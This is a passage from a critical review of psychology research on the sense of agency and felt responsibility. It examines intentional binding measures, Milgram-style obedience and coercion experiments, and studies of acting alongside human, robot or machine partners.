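| Suzuki and colleagues | Interval estimate | Watching a virtual hand | No difference |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann | Interval estimate | Watching a virtual hand | 64, 36 and 32 ms |
| Kong and colleagues | Interval estimate | The experimenter pushing the finger | 17 ms (tone), −7 ms (bulb) |

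Voluntary presses shorten the judged gap less when compared with passive finger movements than when compared with external events. In Kong and colleagues' tone experiment, participants judged the gap to be 49 milliseconds shorter after a voluntary press than after an external event, but they also judged it 32 milliseconds shorter when their finger was pushed. In the bulb experiment, the pushed finger shortened the judged gap slightly more than the voluntary press did. Much of the apparent effect of intention may therefore come from feeling a movement and knowing when to expect it.

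However, Kong and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their title suggests. They used Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A factor above 3 counted as good evidence for extra binding, and one below 1/3 as good evidence against it. The bulb experiment gave 0.15, but the tone experiment gave 0.82, which is inconclusive. A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect, and they allowed for effects of well over 100 milliseconds. If they had expected an effect below about 57 milliseconds, even the bulb result would have been inconclusive. The experiments therefore count against a large effect of intention but could easily have missed a small one.

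The choice of method doesn't settle the disagreement. Most studies that favour intention used the clock, and recent sceptics have mostly used interval estimates, but Wiesing and Zimmermann found an advantage for voluntary presses with interval estimates too. Kong and colleagues cite a 2019 clock experiment in which the advantage disappeared when involuntary movements were equally predictable. In a 2015 clock experiment, binding was weaker than usual but still present when a machine pressed the key with the participant's finger.

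### Whether binding follows felt control

Even if voluntary acts bind slightly more, binding might not vary with how much control people feel. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Intentional Binding*. Participants pressed a key voluntarily in both conditions, which differed only in whether they seemed to cause anything.

Forty participants saw four symbols on a screen, two of them white and two changing colour at random. In one condition they pressed a key for a white symbol, which turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. In the other they pressed a key for a symbol that was already changing, and it changed again after the same delay, apparently by itself. They then reproduced the delay by holding down the space bar. On some trials the researchers also asked how responsible they felt for the colour change.

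Participants felt responsible when the white symbol changed but not when the other one did. Yet they underestimated the gap by 131 milliseconds in the first case and 143 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with the same symbols, the researchers made a more usual comparison, between trials with and without a press before the colour change. Participants underestimated the gap by 149 milliseconds with a press and 79 without one, so the task could detect binding.

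A defender of the measure could point out that the press actually triggered the last change in both conditions, and that the symbols then stopped changing, so participants may have sensed the connection without believing in it. If binding reflects a faint feeling of agency rather than a considered judgement, it could have stayed the same while the ratings fell. But binding would then be no substitute for asking people how responsible they feel.

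Other comparisons with explicit ratings give mixed results. In a study of 39 patients with depression and 42 other people, Vogel and colleagues found no correlation between binding and scores on an agency questionnaire. This is a weak test, because the questionnaire asks about agency in general and not about pressing the space bar in the experiment. But *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2024) also cites several earlier studies in which binding and explicit judgements of agency did not agree.

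*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, a 2026 study in which two people jointly controlled a pointer, however, found a connection between binding and felt agency. As predicted, binding differed between the 22 participants who felt they were intentionally pressing the button during joint control and the 19 who did not. *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency*, also from 2026, reports that both kinds of measure fell after people gazed into a mirror.

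Brain imaging doesn't resolve the matter. The *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis also combined 48 imaging studies and found that voluntary action involved the cerebellum and brain areas that prepare movement. It reasonably proposes that these areas also produce binding, but the imaging studies all used measures of agency other than binding.

Some researchers interpret their results in ways that make the measure almost impossible to refute. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), Mariano and colleagues compared active and passive movements in virtual reality. Participants always reported more agency over active movements. But when the avatar did not mirror their movements, they showed no binding, and at longer delays the gap seemed shorter after passive movements. The researchers concluded that participants lacked an implicit sense of agency, but the results could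 equally mean that the measure had failed.

Cai and colleagues (2024) found that binding increased when people passively watched an avatar's hand that they had controlled earlier. They interpreted this as an illusory sense of agency, whereas Suzuki and colleagues had taken binding without action as a reason to doubt that binding measures agency at all. If researchers always interpret binding without action as an illusion, and reported agency without binding as a missing implicit feeling, no experiment can show that one can occur without the other.

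The measure is also unreliable for individuals. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, reports that 15 of 35 people in one data set and 11 of 20 in another had average action or outcome binding opposite to the expected direction. These counts exaggerate the problem, because an opposite result on either component was enough to be included. If each component were reversed in a quarter of people, independently of the other, then 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, would have at least one opposite result, close to the 43% in the larger data set. The average effect may therefore be real, but nobody could tell from such scores whether a particular technician had felt in control.

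### What else changes binding

In a second experiment, Haggard and colleagues varied the delay between the key press and the tone for 12 new participants. When the delay was always 250 milliseconds, participants judged the tone to be 97 milliseconds earlier than when it sounded alone. When it was always 650 milliseconds, the shift was 11 milliseconds. When the delays came in random order, they judged the tone at 650 milliseconds to be 16 milliseconds later than when it sounded alone. Participants had caused all of these tones, so the loss of binding need not mean that they felt they had done less.

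Kong and colleagues note that with interval estimates, by contrast, binding usually grows with longer delays. The two standard methods can therefore give opposite results for the same change in delay. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study in which people's binding scores on the two methods did not correlate. Render and colleagues report that even within the clock method, people with strong action binding don't tend to have strong outcome binding.

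Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026), in *Method matters*, compared estimating a time gap with reproducing it in two online experiments. In the first, participants either pressed a key that caused an effect or watched an on-screen hand do so, with gaps of 200 to 2,600 milliseconds between the keypress and the effect. Pressing and watching produced different estimates at 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 milliseconds, but different reproductions only at 200. These differences were in the opposite of the expected direction, since the gap seemed longer to participants who pressed the key themselves.

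Silver and colleagues blame a flaw in their design. The on-screen button went down instantly, but a person starts to move before her key press registers, so the gap may seem to begin earlier with a key press. They argue that the two methods should still have agreed, because both used the same flawed comparison. This is fair, but different people used each method, and the researchers excluded 24% to 45% of each group for unusable or erratic answers. These uneven losses could explain some of the disagreement. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that another person had produced the effect. The influence of this information again depended on the method, at gaps of 200 and 1,400 milliseconds.

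Binding also depends on whether the outcome is pleasant. Mariano, Devoto and Zapparoli found stronger binding for positive outcomes than for negative ones, though some morally charged or physically unpleasant outcomes reversed the pattern. Binding may therefore be subject to the self-serving bias it was meant to avoid. Alternatively, people may actually feel less control over bad outcomes, in which case the measure is working as intended. Either way, researchers who study harm can't attribute a difference in binding between painful and harmless outcomes to responsibility.

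### What to infer from a binding result

Suppose technicians press a pump's stop button either on their own initiative or on a supervisor's orders, and they judge the delay before the pump stops to be 40 milliseconds longer when following orders. This shows that orders changed their judgement of time. If the actual delay, the outcome and its predictability were the same in both conditions, it is also some evidence that they felt less in control when following orders. Experiments on coercion use this kind of comparison, which avoids one problem with the older studies because participants move their own finger in both conditions. However, orders could still change how much attention the technicians pay to the button, or how strongly they believe that pressing it stops the pump.

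The result would not show that the technicians felt less responsible for the pump, since people can feel in control without feeling answerable, or the reverse. Researchers have to ask them, even though the technicians have a motive to make excuses. Asking is all the more important because binding and ratings have moved in opposite directions in some experiments where someone else could act instead.

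If binding and ratings both fall, the evidence for a real change in experience is stronger than it would be from either measure alone. Technicians who were making excuses would not easily lengthen their time estimates too, and a quirk of timing is unlikely to explain lower ratings. If only the ratings fall, the technicians may feel less responsible or may just say they do. If only binding falls, there is no good evidence that they feel less responsible.

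## Acting under orders

A technician who lets a pump burn out on her supervisor's orders may say afterwards that the decision was his. She may be describing how the moment felt, or she may just be making an excuse. The psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran the best-known experiments on obedience in the early 1960s, came to believe that obeying an authority changes how people experience their own actions. Later researchers have tested this by comparing people who do the same thing freely and under orders.

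### Milgram's explanation and its rival

Milgram told his volunteers they were in a study of memory. Each played a "teacher" who punished a "learner" in the next room for wrong answers, using a machine with 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was secretly working with Milgram and received no shocks. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with four set phrases, starting with "Please continue". *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* recounts that in the best-known version, volunteers heard the learner's recorded protests and 65% still went to 450 volts.

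Milgram settled on an explanation about a decade later. He argued that people normally direct their own behaviour, but under an authority they can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out that person's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. The name is confusing because people in this state have less sense of agency. "Agent" here means someone who acts on behalf of somebody else, as an estate agent does.

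Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue instead that people do harm when they identify with an authority who presents vicious acts as virtuous. On this view, Milgram's volunteers continued because they believed in the experimenter's scientific purpose. Reicher, Haslam and Smith, in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, contrast this "identification-based followership" with the usual idea that people hand responsibility to those in charge. In Bandura's terms, Milgram's explanation relies on displacement of responsibility, while Haslam and Reicher's relies on moral justification.

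If Milgram is right, people should feel less responsible when they obey. Haslam and Reicher's rival explanation could be true whether or not they do. A volunteer who thinks that science is worth the learner's pain can regard the shocks as her own decision and even take pride in them, or she might feel less responsible, for instance because she sees the research as a joint effort. But if obedient people felt fully responsible at the time, Milgram would be wrong.

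Both explanations can also be true of the same person. Brigaglia (2026), in *Obedience and control*, points out that people sometimes give up judging orders for themselves because they are convinced that doing so is right. A soldier who believes in discipline might stop weighing individual orders, as Milgram describes, because he identifies with the army.

After the experiment, Milgram had volunteers divide 100% of the responsibility for the learner's suffering among the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that those who had refused to continue held themselves mainly responsible, while the fully obedient gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. The difference is in the direction Milgram predicted, but the obedient volunteers still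 held themselves partly responsible. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that people may have felt differently while sitting at the machine. If they did, these ratings can't be used as evidence for Milgram's account either.

Critics also argue that people in an agentic state should have obeyed the clearest order most readily. The experimenter's first three phrases were fairly mild and usually worked, but the fourth told volunteers that they had no choice, and it always led to refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can amount to an order, and that the fourth phrase contradicted an earlier promise that volunteers could leave at any time. This is reasonable, but volunteers who noticed the contradiction and acted on it were evidently still thinking for themselves.

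The evidence for the rival explanation is also indirect. *Shock Treatment* describes a test in which observers read about the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how strongly each would lead volunteers to identify with the experimenter. Obedience had been higher in the versions with higher estimates. But *Shock Treatment* acknowledges that these estimates were retrospective, because Milgram had not measured identification. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite recent research in which people obeyed just as often when the experimenter presented the study as a commercial marketing test rather than as science. If people obey because they believe in a noble cause, fewer should have obeyed in the marketing test.

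### Real shocks, chosen or ordered

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tried to measure people's experience while they were obeying orders, in an experiment where the harm was real. They recruited female students in pairs and gave one of each pair, the agent, two keys. In the first group, one key took five pence from the other woman and gave it to the agent. In the second group, that key gave the other woman a painful electric shock, which made her hand twitch visibly, and earned the agent five pence. The other key did no harm and earned nothing. Each key also set off a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and the agent estimated the delay. The women then swapped roles.

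For 60 trials, the agent chose freely while the experimenters looked elsewhere. For the next 60, an experimenter stood beside her and told her each time whether to do harm. Two control conditions involved no money or shocks. In one, the agent pressed a key whenever she liked. In the other, the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down onto the key.

When free to choose, agents took money on an average of 34 of the 60 trials and gave shocks on 31. Across the two groups (58 women), agents judged the delay before the tone to be 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Caspar and colleagues then repeated the shock version in Brussels with 20 women, whose average estimates were 366 and 424.5 milliseconds respectively. If longer estimates mean a weaker sense of agency, which is open to doubt, the women felt less in control when obeying.

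Orders lengthened the estimates even when the agent was told to leave the other woman alone, and the difference between free and ordered trials was not significantly larger when the agent took money or gave a shock. Agents were probably not protecting themselves from guilt, since they needed no excuse when they did no harm. But this also suggests that the effect has little to do with harm and may occur simply because someone else chooses which key to press.

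In Brussels, the researchers also asked the women how responsible they had felt in each condition and recorded their brain activity with EEG. They measured the N1, a dip in the signal about a tenth of a second after a sound. A more negative value means a stronger response.

| Condition | Rated responsibility | N1 response to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice whether to shock | 87% | −10.7 microvolts |
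| Free key press, nothing at stake | 56% | −11.1 microvolts |
| Ordered to shock or not to shock | 35% | −8.2 microvolts |
| Finger pushed by the experimenter | 18% | −10.0 microvolts |

Rated responsibility fell from 87% to 35%, a very large effect (d = 2.19, based on each participant's change). Calculated the same way, the effect of orders on the judged intervals in this experiment has a d of about 0.63.

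Caspar and colleagues conclude that obeying an order may feel more like a passive movement than a fully voluntary one. The judged intervals fit this conclusion, since they did not differ significantly between ordered presses and pushed fingers. The ratings fit it less well, because women rated themselves about twice as responsible when they had followed orders as when the experimenter had moved their finger, a statistically significant difference. They seem to have distinguished between obeying someone and being physically moved by them.

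The EEG results are harder to interpret. The N1 response to the tone was weaker when the women obeyed orders than when the experimenter pushed their finger. If the N1 measured the sense of agency, this would mean that people feel less control over a key they press on command than over one that somebody else presses with their finger. It seems more likely that the women paid less attention to the tone when an experimenter was standing over them. Other researchers have found the opposite pattern, with weaker responses to sounds that people produce voluntarily. Caspar and colleagues reply that their tones came too late for that weakening.

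The free trials always came before the ordered ones, because the researchers did not want the orders to influence the women's free choices. If people's estimates grow longer as they get tired or bored, this sequence alone could have produced the difference in judged intervals, but it would not easily explain a 52-point drop in responsibility.

### The people who give the orders

If people who obey feel less responsible, the person in command might feel more responsible, or the responsibility might disappear. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested these possibilities with groups of three women, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In the first experiment, the agent either chose whether to give a shock, while the commander watched, or did what the commander told her. Half the groups began with orders, so tiredness could not explain a difference between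 the two conditions.

Agents again judged the delay to be longer under orders (487 milliseconds) than when free (437). They rated their responsibility at 89% when free and 41% when obeying. Commanders rated theirs at 81.5%, not significantly lower than the free agents' rating. The commander's and obedient agent's ratings add up to well over 100%, so the two women didn't divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them.

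Caspar and colleagues draw a gloomier conclusion from the judged intervals. Commanders estimated the delay at 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. The researchers infer that neither woman had a full sense of agency, and suggest that commanders reported high responsibility because they knew they ought to feel it. This seems hasty. Commanders did not press the key, so we would not expect them to feel that they had. But they had decided whether the victim got a shock, so a high responsibility rating was an honest answer.

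In the second experiment, the commander pressed her own key, which displayed an order on the agent's screen. In one condition the agent had to obey the order, and in another she could ignore it. In a third, she had to obey the displayed order, but it matched the commander's choice only half the time, at random, and both women knew this.

| What decided whether there was a shock | Commander's rating | Agent's rating |
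|---|---|---|
| The commander's choice | 90% | 37% |
| Chance | 64% | 36% |
| The agent's choice | 42% | 83% |

The commander's ratings don't match her actual influence. When the computer picked the order at random, her key press made no difference to whether the victim got a shock, but she still rated herself 64% responsible. When agents were free to ignore her, they followed her order about two-thirds of the time, which suggests the order had some influence, but she rated herself only 42% responsible. Perhaps commanders felt responsible for what they had tried to do, and less so when someone else had the final say. Money may also have mattered, because commanders earned nothing from shocks when agents could choose.

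Agents' ratings were almost the same whether their orders came from the commander or were random. Their estimates of the interval were also close, at 413 milliseconds under the commander's orders and 411 under random ones. They estimated a shorter interval, 372 milliseconds, when they could ignore the order. An order appeared on the screen in all three conditions, so merely receiving one can't explain the difference.

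### How large the effect is

The first two papers shared several authors, and in both, participants knew they would change places with the victim. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, replicated the financial version without the role reversal. Forty-five people took part from home during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers analysed data from 42. After explaining the game in a video meeting, the experimenter left. Participants could take small sums from another person, who was actually a confederate. On ordered trials, a recorded male voice told them whether to take the money, and only the ordered key worked. Half the participants started with the ordered trials.

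Participants estimated the delay at 369.75 milliseconds under orders and 348.45 when they chose freely. The effect was in the same direction as before, but the gap was about 21 milliseconds, roughly a third of the original 67. The same researchers' scale of perceived autonomy showed a much clearer change, from 6.0 to 2.5 out of 9.

In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) also used recorded orders, although participants thought the experimenter was speaking live. Twenty-five people gave real shocks from inside an fMRI scanner, and another 25 did the same task outside it. Orders lengthened the judged delay by 16 milliseconds outside the scanner and had no effect inside it.

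| Experiment | How the orders reached the agent | Extra judged delay under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first experiment | Experimenter standing beside her | 67 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second experiment | Experimenter standing beside her | 58.5 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, first experiment | Another participant standing beside her | 50 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, second experiment | Another participant's order on a screen | 41 ms |
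| Akyüz and colleagues, 2024 | Recording, experimenter absent | 21 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside the scanner | Recording | 16 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, inside the scanner | Recording, experimenter in another room | −1 ms |

The effect seems to shrink as the person giving the orders becomes more remote. Similarly, Milgram's volunteers were much more likely to disobey when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. The experimenter's absence is therefore a plausible reason why Akyüz and colleagues found a smaller gap. But the experiments in the table differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

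Trial order probably doesn't explain the gap. In the online replication, the gap was about the same whether participants began with free or ordered trials. The 2018 experiments also balanced the order and still found gaps of 41 and 50 milliseconds.

Removing the role reversal may have mattered. In the original shock group, women who had first been the victim gave more shocks if they had received more. Some of their free choices were revenge, which probably felt more personal than taking a few cents from a stranger online. Akyüz and colleagues also didn't ask participants whether they believed the other person was losing money. Anyone who doubted it had less reason to care about the choice, and 11 of the 42 never took any money.

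The researchers suggest that they underestimated the effect because uncontrolled home settings added noise. Noise would reduce a standardised effect size such as d, but not, by itself, the average gap in milliseconds. Inattention could reduce that gap, because people who move a slider without thinking will give much the same answers in both conditions.

Chance is unlikely to fully explain why the replication found a smaller gap. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published statistics, are roughly 39 to 95 milliseconds for the original gap and 8 to 38 milliseconds for the replication. The second interval is probably too narrow, though. The statistical model allowed participants to differ in how long their estimates were but apparently not in how strongly orders affected them, so it treated about 5,000 trials from 42 people as more independent than they were. Publication bias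 may also have inflated the original estimate.

### When the sense of agency survives

In the scanner experiment, which focused mainly on differences between people, orders had no average effect on judged intervals, but some participants' estimates grew longer under orders and others' did not. Participants whose sense of agency seemed to persist had relatively more activity under orders in part of the medial frontal gyrus, a region near the top of the brain between the two halves. Those whose responsibility ratings fell least showed the same pattern.

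Caspar and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to act autonomously, since other studies have linked this region to choosing between actions and to stopping planned ones. That is possible, but the activity might also reflect a conflict between what participants wanted to do and what the voice told them to do, whether or not they felt in control. With only 25 people, chance variation could also easily look like a stable difference between individuals.

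Participants whose ratings fell more under orders also tended to show a larger change in judged intervals, with a correlation of 0.38. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.67, so the link between the two measures could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

Following orders is part of a soldier's job, so soldiers may respond to orders differently from civilians. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) ran the shock experiment with Belgian officer cadets and civilian students. Civilians judged the intervals to be longer under orders, but junior cadets did not, and it made no difference whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders. In a second study, orders affected senior cadets but not junior cadets or privates.

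Caspar and colleagues conclude that life as a subordinate reduces the sense of agency even when people choose freely, and that officer training may restore it. Their method doesn't support this well, because they expressed each estimate relative to the participant's own average to make groups comparable. People whose estimates are the same in both conditions will then tend to score near zero in both, however much control they generally feel. The data show that orders made no detectable difference to the estimates of junior cadets and privates, but not that these groups felt less control when free.

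Orders weakened the junior cadets' EEG response to the tone, although their judged intervals had not changed. The senior cadets' judged intervals did change under orders, but their EEG response did not weaken. If both measures track the sense of agency, we would not expect orders to affect one measure in junior cadets and the other in senior cadets.

A later brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), found that orders weakened temporal binding whether participants gave the shocks themselves or acted as commanders. It found no reliable difference between soldiers and civilians in the brain areas involved. But it tested only 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, according to AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?*, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

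### Coercion or a lack of choice

Researchers call this the "coercion effect", but nobody in these experiments faced a threat. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge in their study of soldiers that real coercion involves force or threats, which would be unethical to test. An ordered participant differs from a free one in two other ways: somebody tells her what to do, and she no longer chooses between the keys. A technician whose supervisor forbids her to press the stop button experiences both, but a technician whose button is locked, or a drone overseer whose system leaves her a single option, has only lost her choice.

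Most of the evidence suggests that losing the choice is enough to produce the effect. The effect appeared when orders came from a fellow student with no authority, and it was just as large when chance determined the order. An officer's commands had no more effect than a civilian's, and orders to do no harm had about the same effect as orders to do harm. In the online replication, the other key didn't work, so participants could not disobey. Caspar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people had less sense of agency when they had fewer actions to choose from, and suggest that the same mechanism may explain their results.

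Pressure from another person may still add to the effect. If losing the choice were all that mattered, a recorded voice should work as well as an experimenter beside the agent, but the differences in the table suggest that it doesn't. Researchers could separate the two factors by having a person give orders to some participants while both keys work, and having a computer disable one key for others without any order. If the second group's estimates lengthened as much as the first's, the term "coercion effect" would be inaccurate.

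This matters because Milgram's theory is about submitting to authority. If people feel less control whenever they have fewer options, the effect found in these experiments is real but not specific to obedience. The experiments also don't test the rival theory, because nobody asked participants whether they identified with the experimenter or believed that shocking a stranger for five cents served a good purpose.

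### A changed experience or an accurate report

People who rate their responsibility at 35% instead of 87% may be describing a change in how they felt, or they may be correctly reporting that somebody else made the decision. A technician who is forbidden to press the stop button could give the same answer without being in any unusual state of mind.

The strongest evidence that orders change the experience of acting is that judged intervals often change along with ratings. But the two measures diverge too often for this to settle the question. In the scanner, ratings fell by more than half while judged intervals did not change on average. Commanders gave high ratings but did not show any sign of extra binding. Across the experiments, the effect on ratings is always very large, while the effect on intervals ranges from 67 milliseconds to nothing. If a loss of agency caused the drop in ratings,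 we would expect ratings to fall less when the loss was smaller.

Agents who obeyed random orders rated their own responsibility at 36%, compared with 37% when the commander decided. If obedient agents were handing their responsibility to the commander, they should have kept more of it when her choice no longer mattered. The ratings support the simpler reading, in which agents seem to have been reporting that the choice was not theirs, regardless of who or what made it.

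An accurate report can also express a sincere feeling. People may feel less responsible because they know somebody else decided, just as a passenger feels less responsible for the route than the driver does. Researchers could learn more by asking separately who made the decision, how responsible the participant felt and how bad she felt about the result. Akyüz and colleagues did ask about emotions, and found no significant difference in how unpleasant participants found free and ordered trials. The sums may have been too small to upset anyone in either condition.

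None of this establishes whether people who obey orders are less responsible. Caspar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their findings do not legitimise the defence of "only obeying orders", because society can still expect people to resist. Their participants did not fully excuse themselves, and still rated their own responsibility at 35%.

### Whether a weaker sense of agency leads to more harm

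Milgram's theory would matter most if feeling less responsible made people do worse things. The standard experiment can't show this, because the experimenter decides how many shocks an ordered participant should give, and hardly anyone disobeys. In the scanner, participants disobeyed an average of 1.4 of their 48 orders.

The 2018 experiments allowed a better comparison, since commanders and free agents could both choose how many shocks to give. In the first, women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents, 31.6 compared with 29.2 out of 60. In the second, they ordered fewer, 31.3 compared with 36.3. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that agents in the second experiment could avoid blame because the victim couldn't tell whether the agent or the commander had chosen the shock. In the first experiment, they found no connection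 between women showing less sense of agency as commanders and ordering more shocks.

In the online replication, participants who began with ordered trials later took money on 14% of their free trials, compared with 36% for those who chose freely from the start. The first group also felt less free when allowed to choose, so they should have taken money more often if feeling less autonomous made people more harmful. But the researchers treated each of the 2,516 choices as independent in their statistical test, and a few people who always or never took money could account for much of the difference.

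Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, made disobedience easier to study by telling participants that they did not have to follow orders. They ordered 53 officer cadets and 56 civilians to give a shock on 80 of 120 trials in each of two runs. The cadets disobeyed less often, and when they did refuse to give a shock, they showed a weaker sense of agency than the civilians. That fits the idea that a strong sense of agency helps people resist, but other differences between the groups could explain the result. For example, the cadets were more used to taking orders, and they had to donate their earnings to an organisation of their choice, which may have made the shocks easier to justify.

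Other evidence links refusal to felt responsibility rather than to the sense of agency. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter, describes 2011 research by Burger, Girgis and Manning in which a sense of personal responsibility played a crucial role in people's decisions to resist, while concern for the victim often produced only reluctance. But people who have just refused an order have good reason to see themselves as responsible, so the feeling of responsibility may have followed the refusal.

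To find out whether feeling responsible makes people refuse or refusing makes them feel responsible, researchers need to change how responsible people feel and then see how many refuse. Grzyb and Dolinski came closest to doing this, with 80 people in a shortened version of Milgram's experiment that stopped at the tenth switch. Half of them first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner, which the researchers expected would make them feel partly responsible for his mistakes. Of those who had taught him, 22.5% refused to go on to the end, compared with 10% of the others. The group that had taught him also needed urging from the experimenter more often.

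The difference in urging was statistically significant, but the difference in refusals was not. If the true rates were 10% and 22.5%, the researchers would have needed about 135 people in each group, rather than 40, for a good chance of detecting the difference. They also didn't ask anyone how responsible they felt, and eight minutes of working together may simply have made the teachers like the learner more.

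## Acting when someone else could act instead

Darley and Latané never asked their participants how responsible they felt during the young man's seizure. Later researchers designed a game that let them ask a similar question after every decision. A participant can act to limit a loss, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside a partner who could act instead, and then rates how much control she felt. Unlike someone under orders, she is always free to choose, and her button works the same way with or without a partner.

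### Stopping the balloon

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, asked whether people merely make excuses after a bad result or feel less in control when someone else could have acted. *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) details a further version that the team ran in a brain scanner. A man and a woman who did not know each other received instructions together and believed they would play together, with one of them inside the scanner. They actually played separately, and a computer program made the partner's moves.

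On each of 60 trials, a balloon on the screen inflated towards a pin at an unpredictable speed. A participant who pressed a button to stop it lost between 1 and 30 points, generally fewer the longer she waited. If the balloon burst, she lost between 80 and 99. On half the trials her partner could also stop the balloon, and if the partner did, she lost nothing. The best result for her was therefore for the partner to press, and the worst was for both to wait until the balloon burst. She then rated, from 1 to 8, how much control she felt over the number of points she lost.

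The researchers compared only the trials on which the participant stopped the balloon herself, and a frame around her picture on the screen immediately showed her that she had. The 20 people in the scanner still rated their control 0.54 points lower when the partner could have acted (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95). Among 19 people who played outside the scanner, the average drop was about a quarter of a point, which was not significantly different.

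People felt less control the more points they lost, but having a partner lowered their ratings of control by about the same amount after small and large losses. Beyer and colleagues take this as evidence against blame-shifting, because people need an excuse most after a large loss. That's reasonable, but every one of these trials ended in a loss, so participants might have wanted an excuse each time. In the 2017 study, Beyer and colleagues also measured the feedback-related negativity, an EEG response that appears about 200 to 300 milliseconds after someone learns a result. This measure doesn't depend on what people say, and it was weaker when a partner could have acted. Participants may have been following the consequences of their own actions less closely, or they may have been thinking about the partner.

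### Thinking about what the partner will do

Beyer and colleagues suspect that thinking about the partner lowers felt control. A lone technician who sees the warning light only has to decide when to press the stop button. If a colleague is standing at a second button, she also has to guess whether he will press and how long he will wait. This guessing competes with her own decision and makes choosing less fluent, meaning that it takes more effort and feels less smooth. She takes the effort as a sign that she has less control over the result. Earlier experiments support this last step, since people report less control when misleading cues make it harder to choose an action or when they have to hold other information in mind.

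The scans support only part of this explanation. When the partner could act, participants had more activity in the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction, which are often active when people think about others' minds. Participants also tended to give lower control ratings on trials with more precuneus activity, although this link was no longer significant after correction for testing four regions. But the researchers found no sign that precuneus activity accounted for the partner's effect on ratings.

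Activity in the left angular gyrus is a bigger problem for the theory. Earlier work had linked it to difficult choices, and it was higher when participants felt less control. If a partner reduces felt control by making the choice harder, activity should have been higher when the partner could act, but it wasn't. Beyer and colleagues now propose that the activity reflects other kinds of difficulty, which could be true but makes the theory harder to test.

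If the fluency explanation is correct, the partner in this game distracts people rather than taking a share of their responsibility. Beyer and colleagues compare the partner's effect to that of a second task. Doing mental arithmetic while watching the balloon should then lower a lone player's ratings in the same way, which would be easy to check.

### A robot and a faulty pump

Participants might also be right that they have less control when they play with a partner. A lone player who stops the balloon prevents a burst, but if she has a partner, he might have stopped it anyway, so her press may have made no difference to whether it burst. Someone who reasons this way could report less control without being distracted or making excuses.

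*Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) compares playing the balloon game with a robot to playing it with a faulty air pump. In the first experiment, 30 people played alone or with a robot called Cozmo, which could tap a cube to stop the balloon. In the second, another 30 people played with a new air pump or with a faulty one that sometimes broke down before the balloon burst. The researchers programmed the robot and the faulty pump with the same rule. Each could stop the balloon on 60% of shared trials, but only if it was nearly full and the participant had not yet acted, so the pump made a participant's press unnecessary about as often as the robot did.

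The robot lowered control ratings significantly, from 6.50 to 6.23 out of 8. The drop with the faulty pump, from 5.82 to 5.72, was not significant. In a third experiment, with 26 people, a robot and a human partner lowered ratings by similar amounts. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that a partner reduces felt control only if people see it as acting intentionally. That would count against the idea that participants were accurately reporting their influence, because accurate ratings should have fallen as much with the pump as with the robot.

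However, judging by the published statistics, the robot's effect was not significantly larger than the pump's. The data are compatible with a pump effect of nearly 0.3 points, about the same as the robot's. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis, also reports three online experiments in which people felt less control with a partner, whether the researchers described it as a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. A preprogrammed computer seems closer to a pump than to a person. The fact that something else can act may be enough to reduce people's sense of control, whether or not it appears to have intentions.

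### Choosing as a team

In the balloon game, only one player stops each balloon, but El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022) studied decisions that people make together in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*. They analysed data from 40 people who chose repeatedly between two gambles to try to win a bonus. In some rounds the participant chose alone, and in others another player chose for her. She also played rounds with one other player, in which both chose and the game used one of their choices, and rounds in a team of five, in which the majority decided. Participants believed that some gambles were better than others, but every gamble had a 50% chance of winning.

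Rated responsibility fell from choosing alone to choosing in a pair (d = 1.95), from a pair to a group of five (d = 0.96), and from a group of five to having no choice (d = 2.08). These effects were all large and are based on each participant's changes in rating. Teams of both sizes adopted the participant's choice half the time, so being overruled more often does not explain why people felt less responsible in the larger team.

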